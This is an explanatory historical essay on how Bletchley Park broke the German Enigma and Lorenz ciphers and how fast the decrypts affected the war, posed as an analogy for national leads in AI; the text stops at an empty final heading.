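# Bletchley Park codebreaking as a narrow technical lead with a fast military payoff

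## The ciphers, the codebreakers and the question

Bletchley Park is an estate in Buckinghamshire, north-west of London, where Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), worked during the Second World War. From 1940 to 1945 its staff, building on Polish work and later with American help, read much of the German armed forces' enciphered radio traffic. They passed what they learned to commanders at sea and on land, some of whom could act on it within hours. The work stayed secret until the 1970s, and historians have argued since then over how much it helped to win the war.

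### Why the orders went out by radio

Armies prefer to communicate by wire because an enemy has to reach a telephone cable to tap it. The German army laid cable from each headquarters down to the next wherever the front stood still long enough. During its great offensives, however, tank columns covered more ground in a day than signallers could wire, and the aircraft supporting them needed to know where the tanks were, so units on the move reported and took their orders by radio. Radio messages go out in all directions, and a British listening station could take down the same Morse as the German division it was meant for. The army therefore needed ciphers to keep its messages secret.

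Submarines at sea could not use landlines, so Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats from a headquarters on shore, directed them by radio. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), the boats patrolled in search of convoys, the first to sight one reported it by radio, and others then joined that boat for a massed attack, the "wolf pack". These tactics required a great deal of signalling. According to *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977), a boat reported once it had cleared the Bay of Biscay or the passage between Iceland and the Faroes, received a point to steer for, and a day or two later got orders to join a particular pack.

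The German navy kept separate high-frequency circuits for different parts of the ocean and special ones for attacks on convoys, according to a US Navy history, *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*. It also repeated nearly all of this traffic on very low frequencies so that submerged boats could hear it. Dönitz's headquarters knew that Allied stations could take bearings on a transmission, and from January 1943 it repeatedly told captains to send less. But it could hardly impose radio silence and still direct the packs. In the second half of 1944 the boats went back to hunting singly and signalled far less, which was partly why the Allies then knew much less about where they were.

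Codebreakers could read only what the Germans sent by radio, not by land line. As Beesly and colleagues point out, they also could not read what Dönitz discussed with his staff or told his captains before they sailed. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley during the war and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, recalls in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992) that the German forces in western Europe used land lines until the end of 1943. The planners of the Normandy invasion therefore could not learn from decrypts whether the defenders would be too strong, and had to rely on agents, resistance movements, captured documents and air photographs. That changed in early 1944, when the German army and air force began sending radio messages in new ciphers.

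### Ciphers, keys and decrypts

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message, the plain text, into cipher text that looks like nonsense. A key is the secret that completes the rule. For example, the rule might be to move every letter forward in the alphabet by the same number of places. With the key 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN; with the key 5, it becomes FYYFHP. A friend who knows the key can turn the message back at once. An eavesdropper who knows only the rule has to find the key, which here takes at most twenty-five tries.

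The eavesdropper can also use letter frequencies. E is the most common letter in German, as in English, so the most common letter in a long cipher text probably stands for E. Machine ciphers blocked both approaches. They had far more possible keys than anyone could try by hand, and they changed the substitution with every letter typed, so the letters of the cipher text appeared about equally often.

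The German forces used Enigma, a portable machine, for most of their enciphered messages. Its key was a set of physical settings. Operators on a network used a printed list that showed which rotors (wired wheels) to fit that day, in what order and at what setting, and which letters to join with plugs. The operator at the other end set up his machine in the same way. The settings changed at midnight, so codebreakers had to work out once how the machine was built, and then find its settings again every day. German cipher experts assumed that an enemy would capture a machine sooner or later. Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, says they expected such a loss to expose only some messages for a while.

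They also had to do this network by network. Hinsley says that at one point the Germans had about fifty Enigma keys in use, for the army, the navy, the air force, the railways and the secret service. "Key" therefore also means the settings of a whole network. Red was the main air force key, and Shark was the key of the Atlantic U-boats. Breaking one key did not necessarily lead to breaking another. The navy alone used thirteen ciphers, Beesly and colleagues report, and Bletchley never read some of them.

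A decrypt is a message that someone other than the intended reader has turned back into plain text. Finding the day's key for a network was the slow part. Once the staff at Bletchley had it, they could decrypt the rest of that day's messages on the network as they came in.

### What Enigma and Lorenz carried

The Germans used a second machine, made by the Lorenz company, for their most senior commands. Mowry (2014), in *German Cipher Machines of World War II*, puts the dividing line at the headquarters of a field army, a formation of several corps. All the armed forces used Enigma at that level and below, while Lorenz and a related machine served that level and above.

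Enigma and Lorenz worked differently in the signals room. Enigma came in a wooden carrying case. One operator typed the message, lamps lit up to show the cipher letters, and a second operator wrote them down for sending in Morse. Lorenz was an attachment to a teleprinter. The operator typed plain text, the machine enciphered it and could transmit it directly, and the teleprinter at the far end printed the plain text. The British used Fish as the general name for the German teleprinter ciphers and Tunny for the Lorenz machine and its traffic.

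An Enigma message usually concerned something happening that day or the next, such as a U-boat's place in a patrol line or how far the German army had advanced in Greece. Such intelligence soon became outdated. Beesly and colleagues judged that, at sea, events were liable to overtake anything more than forty-eight hours old, leaving it useful only as background.

Lorenz linked Berlin with commanders such as Kesselring in Italy and Rundstedt in France, and its traffic included long-range estimates, situation reports and arguments about what to do next. The network grew from one link to about twenty-two. Hinsley says that from the end of 1942 Bletchley was generally reading four or five links at a time, about five to seven days late. The delay did less harm than it would have with Enigma, because a debate between Berlin and a field marshal about the next stage of a campaign stays useful much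 longer than a submarine's position.

### GC&CS and Ultra

Britain formed GC&CS in 1919 by merging the codebreaking branches of its army and navy, as Science Museum Group's *Government Code and Cipher School* records. Hinsley thinks the merger mattered a good deal because, he says, no other government of the period put all its codebreaking in one place. Between the wars the agency did well with Italian and Spanish messages but made little progress with German ones, according to The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ)*. It had a German section working on Enigma, with a small civilian staff, and moved to Bletchley in August 1939.

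The agency then grew from about 120 people in 1939 to about 7,000 at the beginning of 1944. Most of the newcomers ran the machines, kept the indexes, and sent the results to commands at home and abroad, rather than breaking codes. About three-quarters of the wartime staff were women. The familiar picture of a few brilliant mathematicians fits the first breaks but not the organisation as a whole. In 1946 GC&CS became Government Communications Headquarters, or GCHQ, its current name.

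Ultra is the usual name for what the agency produced, though people who handled the material used the word in different ways. In the Admiralty, the headquarters of the Royal Navy, "Ultra" was only a security marking on outgoing signals, like "Top Secret", and the staff called the intelligence itself "Special Intelligence". Hinsley uses Ultra for the product of breaking the more important enemy ciphers, and that is the sense that has stuck. It covers more than Enigma. Lorenz decrypts were Ultra, and so were those from a machine cipher that the Italians used for Mediterranean shipping, which Bletchley broke in June 1941. (The Italian services otherwise relied mostly on old-fashioned code books, and Hinsley enjoyed the irony that the books they introduced in 1940 proved unbreakable when the machines did not.)

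Plenty of useful intelligence came from sources other than Ultra, such as prisoners, air photographs and bearings on transmitters. Another source was traffic analysis, which means learning from who signals to whom, and how often, without reading the messages. The British also broke simpler codes used by units in the field. Hinsley reckoned that the British defeat of the Italian army in North Africa in February 1941 owed more to those field codes than to Ultra.

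### Timeline

Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at Poland's cipher bureau, worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma in December 1932, helped by documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. The Poles showed their work to the British and French on 25 and 26 July 1939, weeks before the German invasion. Bletchley regularly read German air force messages from the spring of 1940; Beesly and colleagues date the first of these breaks to April. It began reading U-boat traffic regularly in June 1941, after the Royal Navy captured an Enigma and its instructions from the submarine U-110. At the start of February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to Shark, which Bletchley could not read until December. Bletchley first broke Lorenz by hand, and regularly read the link between Berlin and Kesselring from the end of May 1943. Colossus, an electronic machine built for the Lorenz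 work, followed in 1944. The codebreaking became public in the 1970s. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, credits the disclosure to Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had dealt with the Poles, and F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the delivery of Ultra to British commanders.

Because of the long secrecy, anyone who wrote about the war before the 1970s either did not know about Ultra or could not mention it, so the older histories credit its effects to something else. The first books after the disclosure tended to overstate its role. Patrick Beesly, who had been deputy chief of the Admiralty's submarine tracking room, complained that they left readers thinking the British had known every German move from mid-1940 and had hardly needed men, ships and aircraft. Hinsley and Beesly were both insiders with good reason to be proud of the work, which makes their warnings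 against overrating it more persuasive.

### The question

New technologies often take decades to produce large benefits, because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to change first. Bletchley looks like an exception. Hinsley reports that U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. Bletchley began reading their signals in June, the Admiralty used the decrypts to steer convoys around the U-boats, and from July to December the average was 120,000 tons. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean in those months, so the decrypts were not the only cause. Even so, a technical edge held by a small group of people seems to have changed a major campaign almost at once. Did the decrypts really have that effect, and if so, what made it possible?

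The answer matters in debates about a national lead in artificial intelligence. If a narrow technical lead can change a military contest within months, even a short lead in AI could be very valuable. But if Bletchley's lead helped only because Britain already had the ships, staffs and habits to use it, a country without their equivalents might lose its lead before gaining much from it.

How quickly codebreaking produced military results depends on the starting point. Sinkings fell about two months after the capture of U-110, but more than eight years after the Polish break. The air force decrypts of 1940 came between the two, and they suggest that a breakthrough was not enough by itself. Bletchley produced them in quantity during the fighting in Norway and France, but the British could make no practical use of them because they had neither secure procedures for passing the contents to commanders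 nor people with the experience to interpret them. Hinsley holds that Ultra contributed nothing to the war until the spring of 1941, and he sees no substance in the claims that it helped in the Battle of Britain.

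## How Enigma was broken

The codebreakers could find the right Enigma setting without trying every one because the machine's wiring had regular features they could test for, and German procedure kept giving them material to test. When the procedure changed, they could lose access to a network's messages overnight.

### One letter through the machine

Durand-Richard and Guillot, in *From Poznań to Bletchley Park*, reproduce the entry for 4 May 1937 from an Enigma key list. It specifies rotors III, I and II from left to right, rings at 16, 11 and 13, starting positions 1, 12 and 22, and seven plugboard leads, including C to O and D to I. Each rotor was a disc with 26 contacts on each face and fixed wires crossing between them. The ring around it carried the letters and a notch that made the next rotor move. Each lead in the plugboard, on the front of the machine, swapped a pair of letters.

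Suppose the machine holds rotors I, II and III, all showing A with their rings at A, and that a plugboard lead joins T to A. The operator presses T, and the right-hand rotor moves on one step. Current runs from the T key to the plugboard, which swaps T for A. The right-hand rotor carries the current from A to C, the middle rotor from C to D, and the left-hand rotor from D to F. The reflector, a fixed disc whose wires join the 26 letters in thirteen pairs, sends F back as S. On the return journey, the left-hand rotor happens to leave S unchanged, the middle rotor turns it into E, and the right-hand rotor turns E into B. B has no lead, so the lamp under B lights, showing the cipher letter.

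If the operator presses T again, the right-hand rotor moves another step and the current takes a different route. The middle rotor moves about once in 26 letters and the left-hand one about once in 650. The sequence of substitutions repeats only after 16,900 letters, which is much longer than any message.

The route also works backwards. On a machine in the same position, pressing B lights T, so the receiving operator only had to type the cipher text. The reflector made this possible, but it also introduced a weakness. It never sent current back along the wire it came in on, so no letter could be enciphered as itself.

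### Why the number of keys misled

With five rotors to choose from, the daily settings multiply as follows:

- Three rotors out of five, in order, give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 rotor orders.
- Three rotors with 26 positions each give 26³ = 17,576 positions.
- Ten plugboard leads give 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰), or about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ pairings. (The divisions remove arrangements that differ only in the order of the six unplugged letters, the order of the leads, or which end of a lead goes where.)

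The product is about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. A machine that tested a million settings a second would need about five million years to try them all. Weinbaum, in *Action This Day*, also counts the ring settings, which makes the total 676 times larger. But the rings mattered less to codebreakers, who could leave them until last because, over a short stretch of text, moving a ring has the same effect as moving its rotor the other way.

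The total number of keys is a poor measure of how secure the machine was. A simple cipher that uses one scrambled alphabet throughout has 26! or about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, over two million times as many as Enigma, yet people solve such ciphers for fun because they can work out one letter at a time. Nearly all of Enigma's keys came from the plugboard, which only swapped letters and made the same swaps all day. A method that could test the rotors without knowing the plugboard settings would have only 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 settings to search. Both the Poles and the British found such methods.

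German attempts to make the key lists look random reduced the search further. A wartime bombe report on the website Codes and Ciphers explains how to skip "crashing" rotor orders, which put a rotor in the same position as in an order already known. If the known orders were 3-2-1 and 4-5-2, for example, only 15 of the 60 orders remained. If the compilers of a list made sure that letters left unplugged one day were always plugged the next, a codebreaker who had solved the first day could also rule out many plugboard settings for the second.

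### The Polish break

The Poles first had to find out how the rotors were wired. Their cipher bureau had run a course in cryptology at Poznań for mathematics students who knew German. Rejewski recalls that it gave him and two other graduates of the course, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki, permanent jobs on 1 September 1932. They were helped by photographs of two Enigma manuals, for which French intelligence had paid Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a clerk in the German cipher office, 10,000 marks in November 1931. French and British experts had seen the same documents and thought them of little use, according to Durand-Richard and Guillot.

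The manuals explained the procedure but did not give the wiring. Each operator chose his own three-letter message key so that the day's messages would not all begin at the same rotor position. He enciphered the key twice at the day's common starting position and sent the six resulting letters ahead of the message. The repetition let the receiver check for mistakes, but it also meant that the first and fourth letters stood for the same plain letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

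Rejewski linked these pairs into chains. If one message had D in first place and V in fourth, another V and P, and a third P and F, he had the chain D-V-P-F, which would eventually lead back to D. Durand-Richard and Guillot calculate that completing a day's chains took 74 messages on average. Rejewski proved that the chain lengths always come in equal pairs. In Weinbaum's example, the chains contain 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 letters. Using this theorem and guessing that some operators had lazily chosen keys such as AAA, Rejewski could work out the six substitutions that had produced the six letters.

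Rejewski then wrote each substitution as an equation whose unknowns were the plugboard, the right-hand rotor and everything to the left of it. Schmidt had also sold key lists, which gave Rejewski the plugboard settings for two months. Usually only the right-hand rotor moved during the first six letters, so the part to its left was the same in all six equations and he could eliminate it. The only remaining unknown was the wiring of the right-hand rotor. Dilly Knox's small British team had been working on the same problem. Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, says they were close and failed only because they did not make a guess that seems obvious in retrospect.

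The Poles also used the chains to find the daily keys. Changing the plugboard changes which letters are in a chain but not the chain's length, which depends only on the rotors. The Germans then had only three rotors, which could be placed in 6 orders and set to 17,576 starting positions, giving 105,456 settings. The Poles built a device called the cyclometer to catalogue the chain lengths for every setting.

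On 15 September 1938 the Germans abolished the common starting position. Each operator now chose a different one for every message and sent it unenciphered, so the Poles could no longer build chains across messages. Operators still enciphered each message key twice, and sometimes the same cipher letter appeared in, for example, the first and fourth places. Only some rotor positions can produce such a repeat, whatever the plugboard settings. Zygalski marked those positions as holes in large sheets of paper. He could then stack the sheets for a day's repeats, shifted to match the starting positions, and look for a place where light came through all of them. Rejewski's bomba, a motor-driven machine made of several Enigmas, searched for repeats automatically, but it worked only if the repeated letter was not connected to another on the plugboard.

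The Germans added two more rotors in December 1938. The Poles worked out the wiring of both, but they now had sixty rotor orders to test instead of six. Gouaze (1983), in *Needles and Haystacks*, explains that they needed ten times the equipment and hand-cut sheets, and could not afford them. They went on reading the Nazi security service's messages, a small part of the traffic, until July 1939, because its operators had kept to the older procedure. The Germans also added plugboard leads, which left the bomba fewer letters to work with. Welchman considers the bomba already ineffective when the Poles showed it to the British in July 1939.

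The British could afford to make the sheets, and in January 1940 the Polish team, by then in France, used a set from Bletchley to make the first wartime break. In May 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering the message key twice, which made the sheets useless. Bletchley's army and air force team, known as Hut 6 after the wooden building it worked in, kept breaking messages by exploiting operators' mistakes. Some operators chose predictable message keys, such as a girlfriend's initials or neighbouring letters on the keyboard. Others set the rings in the morning and hardly moved the rotors before their first message, so its starting position gave away the ring settings. John Herivel, a new recruit, had predicted this habit before it became common.

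All the Polish methods exploited the doubled message key, which the Germans could abolish with a single order. The British therefore needed a method based on the content of the messages.

### Cribs and the bombe

A crib is a guess at part of the plain text, and military messages are full of set phrases that can serve as cribs. Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, so the codebreaker can slide the crib along the cipher text and reject any position where a letter in the crib lines up with the same letter in the cipher text. A 20-letter crib passes this check at a wrong position with probability (25/26)²⁰, or about 0.46, so the check removes just over half of the wrong positions.

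Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, designed the British bombe to search for the rotor setting that fitted a crib. *Turing's Treatise on Enigma* (Turing, 1999), which he wrote at Bletchley during the war, uses the phrase *Keine Zusätze zum Vorbericht*, "no additions to the preliminary report", as its example. Five of the phrase's 25 positions are enough to show the method. The last column gives some of the swaps that the rotors and reflector make at each position, without the plugboard, when the rotor setting is right.

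| Position | Plain letter | Cipher letter | Some swaps made by the rotors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | E | A | L–H, X–N |
| 3 | I | E | L–S, X–H |
| 5 | E | A | L–H, N–W |
| 10 | E | I | L–S, H–I |
| 23 | I | A | H–S |

The codebreaker draws a diagram called a menu, with a line joining each plain letter to its cipher letter. Two lines join E and A, at positions 2 and 5, forming a loop. The codebreaker guesses that the plugboard pairs E with X. At position 2, the plugboard then turns E into X, and the rotors turn X into N. The result was A, so the plugboard must pair A with N. At position 5, the plugboard turns A into N, and the rotors turn N into W. The other letter there is E, so the plugboard must pair E with W. A letter can be paired with only one other, so the guess of X is wrong.

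The codebreaker next guesses L. The rotors turn L into H at position 2 and H back into L at position 5, so there is no contradiction. The loop through positions 3 and 10 goes from L to S and back to L, and the loop through positions 2, 23 and 3 goes from L to H to S and back to L. The guess passes every test, although the codebreaker knows nothing about most of the plugboard.

The bombe did this electrically, with a current representing the guess. It contained many sets of rotors without plugboards, connected according to the menu and turning together through all 17,576 positions. Turing saw that it was worth continuing after the first contradiction. Each deduction works in both directions, so if X leads to W, then W is also wrong, and it leads to further wrong letters. He connected the end of each loop back to the beginning so that current entering at X spread to the other wrong partners.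 In his example, the current reaches 25 of the 26 terminals for E and leaves only L dead. At a wrong rotor setting it would almost always reach all 26, so the bombe stopped whenever the current failed to reach them all.

Some stops were false. As a simple model, assume that at a wrong rotor setting each loop turns the guessed letter into a random letter, which matches the guess one time in 26. A particular guess then passes all three loops with probability 1/26³. There are 26 possible guesses for E's partner, so on average one wrong setting in 26², or 676, produces a false stop. Across all 1,054,560 settings, that gives about 1,560 false stops. A fourth loop cuts the number by a factor of 26, to about 60.

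Someone had to check each stop by hand. The bombe report on Codes and Ciphers estimates that one man could comfortably handle at most about four per rotor order, and Turing thought more than five hardly feasible. Three loops give 26 stops per order, which is far too many, while four loops give only one. The early bombe therefore needed long cribs with many loops, but most of the cribs Bletchley could get were much shorter.

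Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician and the organiser of Hut 6, solved this with an attachment called the diagonal board. It used the fact that plugboard leads work both ways, so if A's partner is N, then N's partner is A. In Turing's example, the wrong guess X makes N the partner of A. N also stands against D at position 4 of the crib. The board carried the current from A's row of terminals to N's, which led to a new deduction about D. Without the board, the machine could follow deductions only along the lines of the menu.

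Turing's table of expected stops implies that, for a connected menu of ten letters, the diagonal board cut false stops to about 1.6 per cent of the number without it. With three loops, such a menu gives about 25 false stops across all sixty wheel orders, instead of 1,560. A connected menu of sixteen letters with no loops gives only about one per order. These figures are rough, because Weinbaum simulated the bombe and found that Turing's formula does not predict its behaviour accurately.

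A bombe took 15 to 20 minutes to test one rotor order, so a single machine needed most of a day to test all sixty. The crib also had to avoid the point where the middle rotor moved, or the codebreakers had to guess that point and drop a few letters around it. But the method no longer depended on how operators sent their message keys. The Germans could have stopped it by removing set phrases from their messages, but that is much harder to enforce across thousands of operators than a change in procedure.

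### Naval Enigma

The German navy was more careful. It issued eight rotors, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders, and from May 1937 it hid the message setting with a separate code. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* gives an example. The operator chose two three-letter groups, YVT and YLA, added a random letter to each, and wrote them one above the other as QYVT and YLAG. He then replaced each vertical pair (QY, YL, VA and TG) with another pair from a printed bigram table and sent the result, UB LK RS PW, with the message. The receiver reversed the substitution and typed one of the groups into his Enigma at the day's common starting position to get the message setting. An outsider without the tables learned nothing from the eight letters.

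Turing led the attack on naval Enigma in Hut 8. In 1940 his team had few bombes and poor cribs. Earlier captures had supplied the three extra naval rotors, and in April the Royal Navy seized a disguised German vessel, *Schiff 26*, carrying papers that let Hut 8 read six days of traffic. According to Erskine's *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (2008), sailors seem to have looted the ship before intelligence officers could search it properly. The head of Bletchley's naval section later thought this might have delayed the codebreaking by a year, which Erskine finds plausible, though nobody can prove it.

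The next important haul came in March 1941 from the trawler *Krebs*, which was carrying the keys for February. Hut 8 could use these to read messages and work back to the bigram tables. About nine in ten genuine signals contained EINS, the German for "one", so the staff enciphered EINS at all 16,900 positions of the day's machine and searched the traffic for the results. About one match in four was real, and each real match revealed a message's starting position and up to three entries in the tables.

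The navy then seized the weather ships *München* and *Lauenburg* in May and June 1941, as well as the submarine U-110. The tables changed on 15 June, but Hut 8 could easily reconstruct the new ones with the captured keys for June and July. Erskine reports that the June keys let Hut 8 read the main naval key, Dolphin, without delay about two months earlier than it otherwise could have. Hut 8 had to find later keys itself.

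Testing 336 rotor orders was the main obstacle. A bombe could do about 50 runs a day, and in June 1941 Hut 8 could generally use only one, so a full search would have taken nearly a week. Turing had invented a way to shorten the search, called Banburismus after the town of Banbury, where a printer made the long sheets it used.

Suppose two messages have the indicators RWC and RWL after the codebreakers have removed the bigram code. Both operators typed their indicators at the same starting position, so the left and middle rotors began in the same place and only the right-hand rotor's position differed. The two messages passed through the same sequence of substitutions, one a few letters ahead of the other. The staff punched each message as holes in a sheet, slid one sheet over the other, and counted the places where the letters matched.

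Two letters match one time in 26 in random text, but about one time in 17 in German, because German uses some letters much more than others. If the sheets are correctly aligned, both letters at each position were enciphered with the same substitution, so matching plain letters give matching cipher letters, and the cipher text has the higher match rate too. Różycki had used the same effect before the war to identify the right-hand rotor.

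Turing added a precise way of scoring evidence using Bayes' rule, which gives how much an observation should change the odds on a hypothesis. The unit was the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and scores from separate observations can be added together.

- A match is 26/17 times as likely if the alignment is right, and scores 10 × log₁₀(26/17) = +1.85 decibans.
- A mismatch is (16/17)/(25/26), or 0.979, times as likely, and scores −0.093 decibans.

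Two sheets overlap by 200 letters and match in 15 places. Chance would give about eight matches and a correct alignment about twelve. The score is 15 × 1.85 − 185 × 0.093, or about +10.5 decibans, which multiplies the odds that this alignment is correct by 11. The sheets could lie up to 25 letters apart in either direction, so there are about 50 possible alignments. If all were equally likely at the start, the odds are still more than 4 to 1 against this one. The staff therefore had to combine many pairs of messages and look for a consistent set of distances. Erskine says they ideally needed 400 messages in a day.

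Those distances helped to identify the rotors because the notches that moved the next rotor were at different letters on different rotors. Sale explains that if the codebreakers could show that the next rotor had not moved in a certain part of the alphabet, they could exclude any rotor with its notch there. According to Erskine, Banburismus reduced the 336 possible rotor orders to between 3 and 60. One bombe could test that many in a day or so, and Hut 8 relied on the method until bombes became plentiful in 1943. Rotor orders usually stayed in force for two days, so the second day's work was quicker still.

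### The fourth rotor and Shark

From 1 February 1942, the U-boats used a machine with a fourth rotor for Shark. This rotor sat to the left of the other three and did not turn during a message, but the operator could set it to any of 26 positions. A full test therefore took 26 times as many runs, 8,736 instead of 336, or about 175 days on one bombe. Banburismus could not shorten the search, because it would have needed about 7,800 messages a day, many more than any four-rotor key ever carried.

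Hut 8 already knew how the new four-rotor machine worked, having reconstructed the wiring of the fourth rotor and its reflector at the end of 1941. But it had just lost its best source of cribs, the U-boats' weather reports. U-boats put these reports into a short code from a printed book and then enciphered the result on Enigma. A shore station decoded them and rebroadcast the observations in a simpler cipher, which Bletchley could read. With a captured copy of the book, Hut 8 could turn the observations back into the exact text that the U-boat had enciphered. This stopped working when the Germans brought in a new edition of the book on 20 January 1942, twelve days before they introduced the new machine.

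The new edition came from U-559, which British ships forced to the surface in the Mediterranean in October 1942. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and a sixteen-year-old canteen assistant, Tommy Brown, got its books out. Fasson and Grazier drowned when the submarine sank. They were probably trying to recover the Enigma machine, which, as Erskine points out, Hut 8 did not need. Hut 8 received the books on 24 November and broke into Shark on 13 December.

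The weather signals also removed most of the extra work. With the fourth rotor in one position, the new machine behaved exactly like the old one, so that a boat could communicate with stations that had only three rotors. The boats used this position for their weather reports, so Hut 8 could find the day's rotors and plugboard with an ordinary three-rotor search. It then needed at most 26 trials to find the fourth rotor's position for the other messages.

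The weather book changed again on 10 March 1943, and Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might lose Shark for months. Hut 8 was reading Shark again within nine days, using another book from U-559, which held the short code for reporting convoys. British direction-finding stations supplied the likely positions of the boats. From 10 March to 30 June, Hut 8 solved Shark for 90 of the 112 days.

A crib from an ordinary message still required the full four-rotor search, because the fourth rotor's position was unknown. For such cribs the Allies needed faster bombes built for four rotors, which the US Navy began to provide in the summer of 1943. Until then, the Allies relied heavily on two books from a sinking submarine to read Shark.

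### Where the methods failed

A bombe was useless without a good crib. In August 1940 Frank Birch, who ran Bletchley's naval section, complained that Turing and his colleague Peter Twinn were brilliant but not practical, and were wasting cribs that he thought 90 per cent certain. Although Birch was responsible for supplying the cribs, he had misunderstood the problem. The cribs had something like 100,000 possible versions, and Erskine estimates that testing them would have taken at least eight months, even with enough bombes and staff.

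Good operators could also defeat the codebreakers. If they chose random message keys and moved their rotors properly, Hut 6 lost the mistakes it had depended on in the summer of 1940. If they varied their wording too, it had no cribs. The German navy also sent dummy messages, mostly strings of consonants, which distorted the letter counts and sometimes made Banburismus impossible. Hut 8 did not solve the traffic of 8 May 1940 until November, when Hugh Foss succeeded after others had given up.

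Some naval keys were never read, and Bletchley could lose the ability to read a key it had already broken for days at a time. Solutions of Shark sometimes came a week or more late, and a few days of traffic have never been solved. Hut 8's successors solved the Shark messages of 2 June 1943 on 15 June 1945, five weeks after Germany surrendered.

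## How the Lorenz teleprinter cipher was broken

The Bletchley codebreakers worked out the whole design of the Lorenz machine from one operator's mistake in August 1941. They had only radio signals to work from and didn't see a Lorenz machine until the last weeks of the war in Europe. Their work on Enigma had been helped by Polish reconstructions, captured papers and sometimes captured machines.

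### Adding a key stream

A teleprinter sends each character as five signals, each either a pulse or no pulse. With 1 for a pulse and 0 for no pulse, M is 00111, N is 00110 and T is 00001. Five signals give 32 combinations, enough for the alphabet, a space and controls such as the shift between letters and figures.

The Lorenz machine generated a stream of characters, called the key stream, and added it to the message one character at a time. Two equal signals add up to 0 and two different ones to 1, a rule now known as exclusive-or. For example, the signals for the letters M and N add up to those for T. Adding N again turns T back into M, so the receiving machine could decipher a message by adding the same key stream.

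A truly random key stream, used only once, would have been unbreakable, but both ends would have needed a copy. The Lorenz machine used twelve wheels to generate a substitute. Each wheel had cams around its edge, which the operator could set to give 1 or 0 as they passed a switch.

| Wheels | Number of cams | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Five chi wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | All move one place at every character |
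| Five psi wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All move together or all stand still |
| Two motor wheels | 61, 37 | The first moves at every character and controls the second, which controls the psi wheels |

At each step the machine added a character from the five chi wheels to one from the five psi wheels to make a character of key stream. The wheels had about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ possible starting positions. As with Enigma, that number is a poor measure of how hard the cipher was to break.

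### One message sent twice

On 30 August 1941 an operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters on the only Lorenz radio link then running. According to Copeland's *Colossus*, atmospheric noise spoiled it and the receiving operator asked for it again. The sender reset his wheels to the same starting positions and sent the message again, with abbreviations and other small changes. Both transmissions opened with the letters HQIBPEXEZMUG, which gave the starting positions of the twelve wheels, so the British could see that he had reused them.

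Bletchley called two messages enciphered with the same key stream a depth. An exact repeat would have produced the same cipher text and added nothing, but the sender made changes, and the codebreakers could work from the differences. In this invented example, the operator first types NUMBER FIVE and then shortens it to NR FIVE. The slash stands for 00000.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
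| First plain text | N | U | M | B | E | R | space |
| Second plain text | N | R | space | F | I | V | E |
| Key stream | A | H | L | T | O | Q | T |
| First cipher text | K | W | C | D | B | X | H |
| Second cipher text | K | V | P | X | V | D | Z |
| Sum of the cipher texts | / | F | O | H | U | H | S |

An eavesdropper has only the two cipher texts. Adding them together cancels the key stream, because it occurs once in each, and leaves the sum of the two plain texts. Each correct guess about one message then reveals the matching part of the other. Suppose the eavesdropper guesses that one message begins with NUMBER and adds those letters to the sum. The result is NR FIV, which makes sense as the start of the other message. The next letter there is surely E, and adding E to S, the next letter of the sum, gives a space, which confirms that NUMBER ends there.

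John Tiltman, an army officer who had been breaking codes since 1920, spent ten days doing this with the real pair of messages. He tried *geheim* ("secret") in one message and got *eratta* in the other, which he could extend to *militaerattache*. Once he had enough fragments, he saw that long stretches of the two messages were the same text, slightly offset, and he read both to the end. Adding the plain text to the cipher text then gave him about 4,000 characters of key stream.

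### Tutte's deduction

Other members of Bletchley's Research Section studied the key stream for three months without working out how the machine had made it. The head of the section then gave a copy to William Tutte, a young Cambridge chemist turned mathematician. More than fifty years later, Tutte said in his lecture *FISH and I* that he had little faith in his first idea but thought it best to look busy.

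Tutte took only the first of the five signals in each character, which gave him a string of about 4,000 zeros and ones. He planned to write the string out in rows and look for patterns that recurred in the same columns of successive rows, as they would if the row length was a multiple of the number of positions on a wheel. In twelve-letter groups such as HQIBPEXEZMUG, operators used 25 different letters in each of the first eleven places but only 23 in the last, so he tested both numbers at once as possible wheel sizes, using rows of 25 × 23 = 575.

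The columns showed little, but he noticed many repeats along a diagonal. A pattern that recurs every 574 places will slip one column to the left in each new row of 575. He rewrote the string in rows of 574 and found plenty of repeats. He then tried rows of 41, which divides 574, and found more. A wheel with 41 positions had helped to make the first signal.

The 41-position wheel alone would have produced a perfect repetition, so something else was disturbing the pattern. Tutte worked out that the machine was adding the output of a second wheel, the psi wheel, which had 43 positions and sometimes stood still. The Germans had set the psi wheel with too many runs of the same signal, and each pause made the runs longer. During a run of zeros the key stream copied the 41-place pattern, and during a run of ones it copied the pattern with zeros and ones exchanged, so short pieces of the pattern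 kept returning.

The rest of the section joined in to analyse the other four signals, and by January 1942 they had worked out the whole machine. Tutte thought it an exaggeration to give him all the credit. He said that if he had missed the diagonal, he would have gone on to the fifth signal, where the chi wheel does have 23 positions and his first guess would have worked. People would then have praised his reasoning instead of his luck. He thought the machine could have stayed secret if the Germans had made only one of two mistakes, setting the psi wheels badly or allowing the long depth.

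### Patterns and settings

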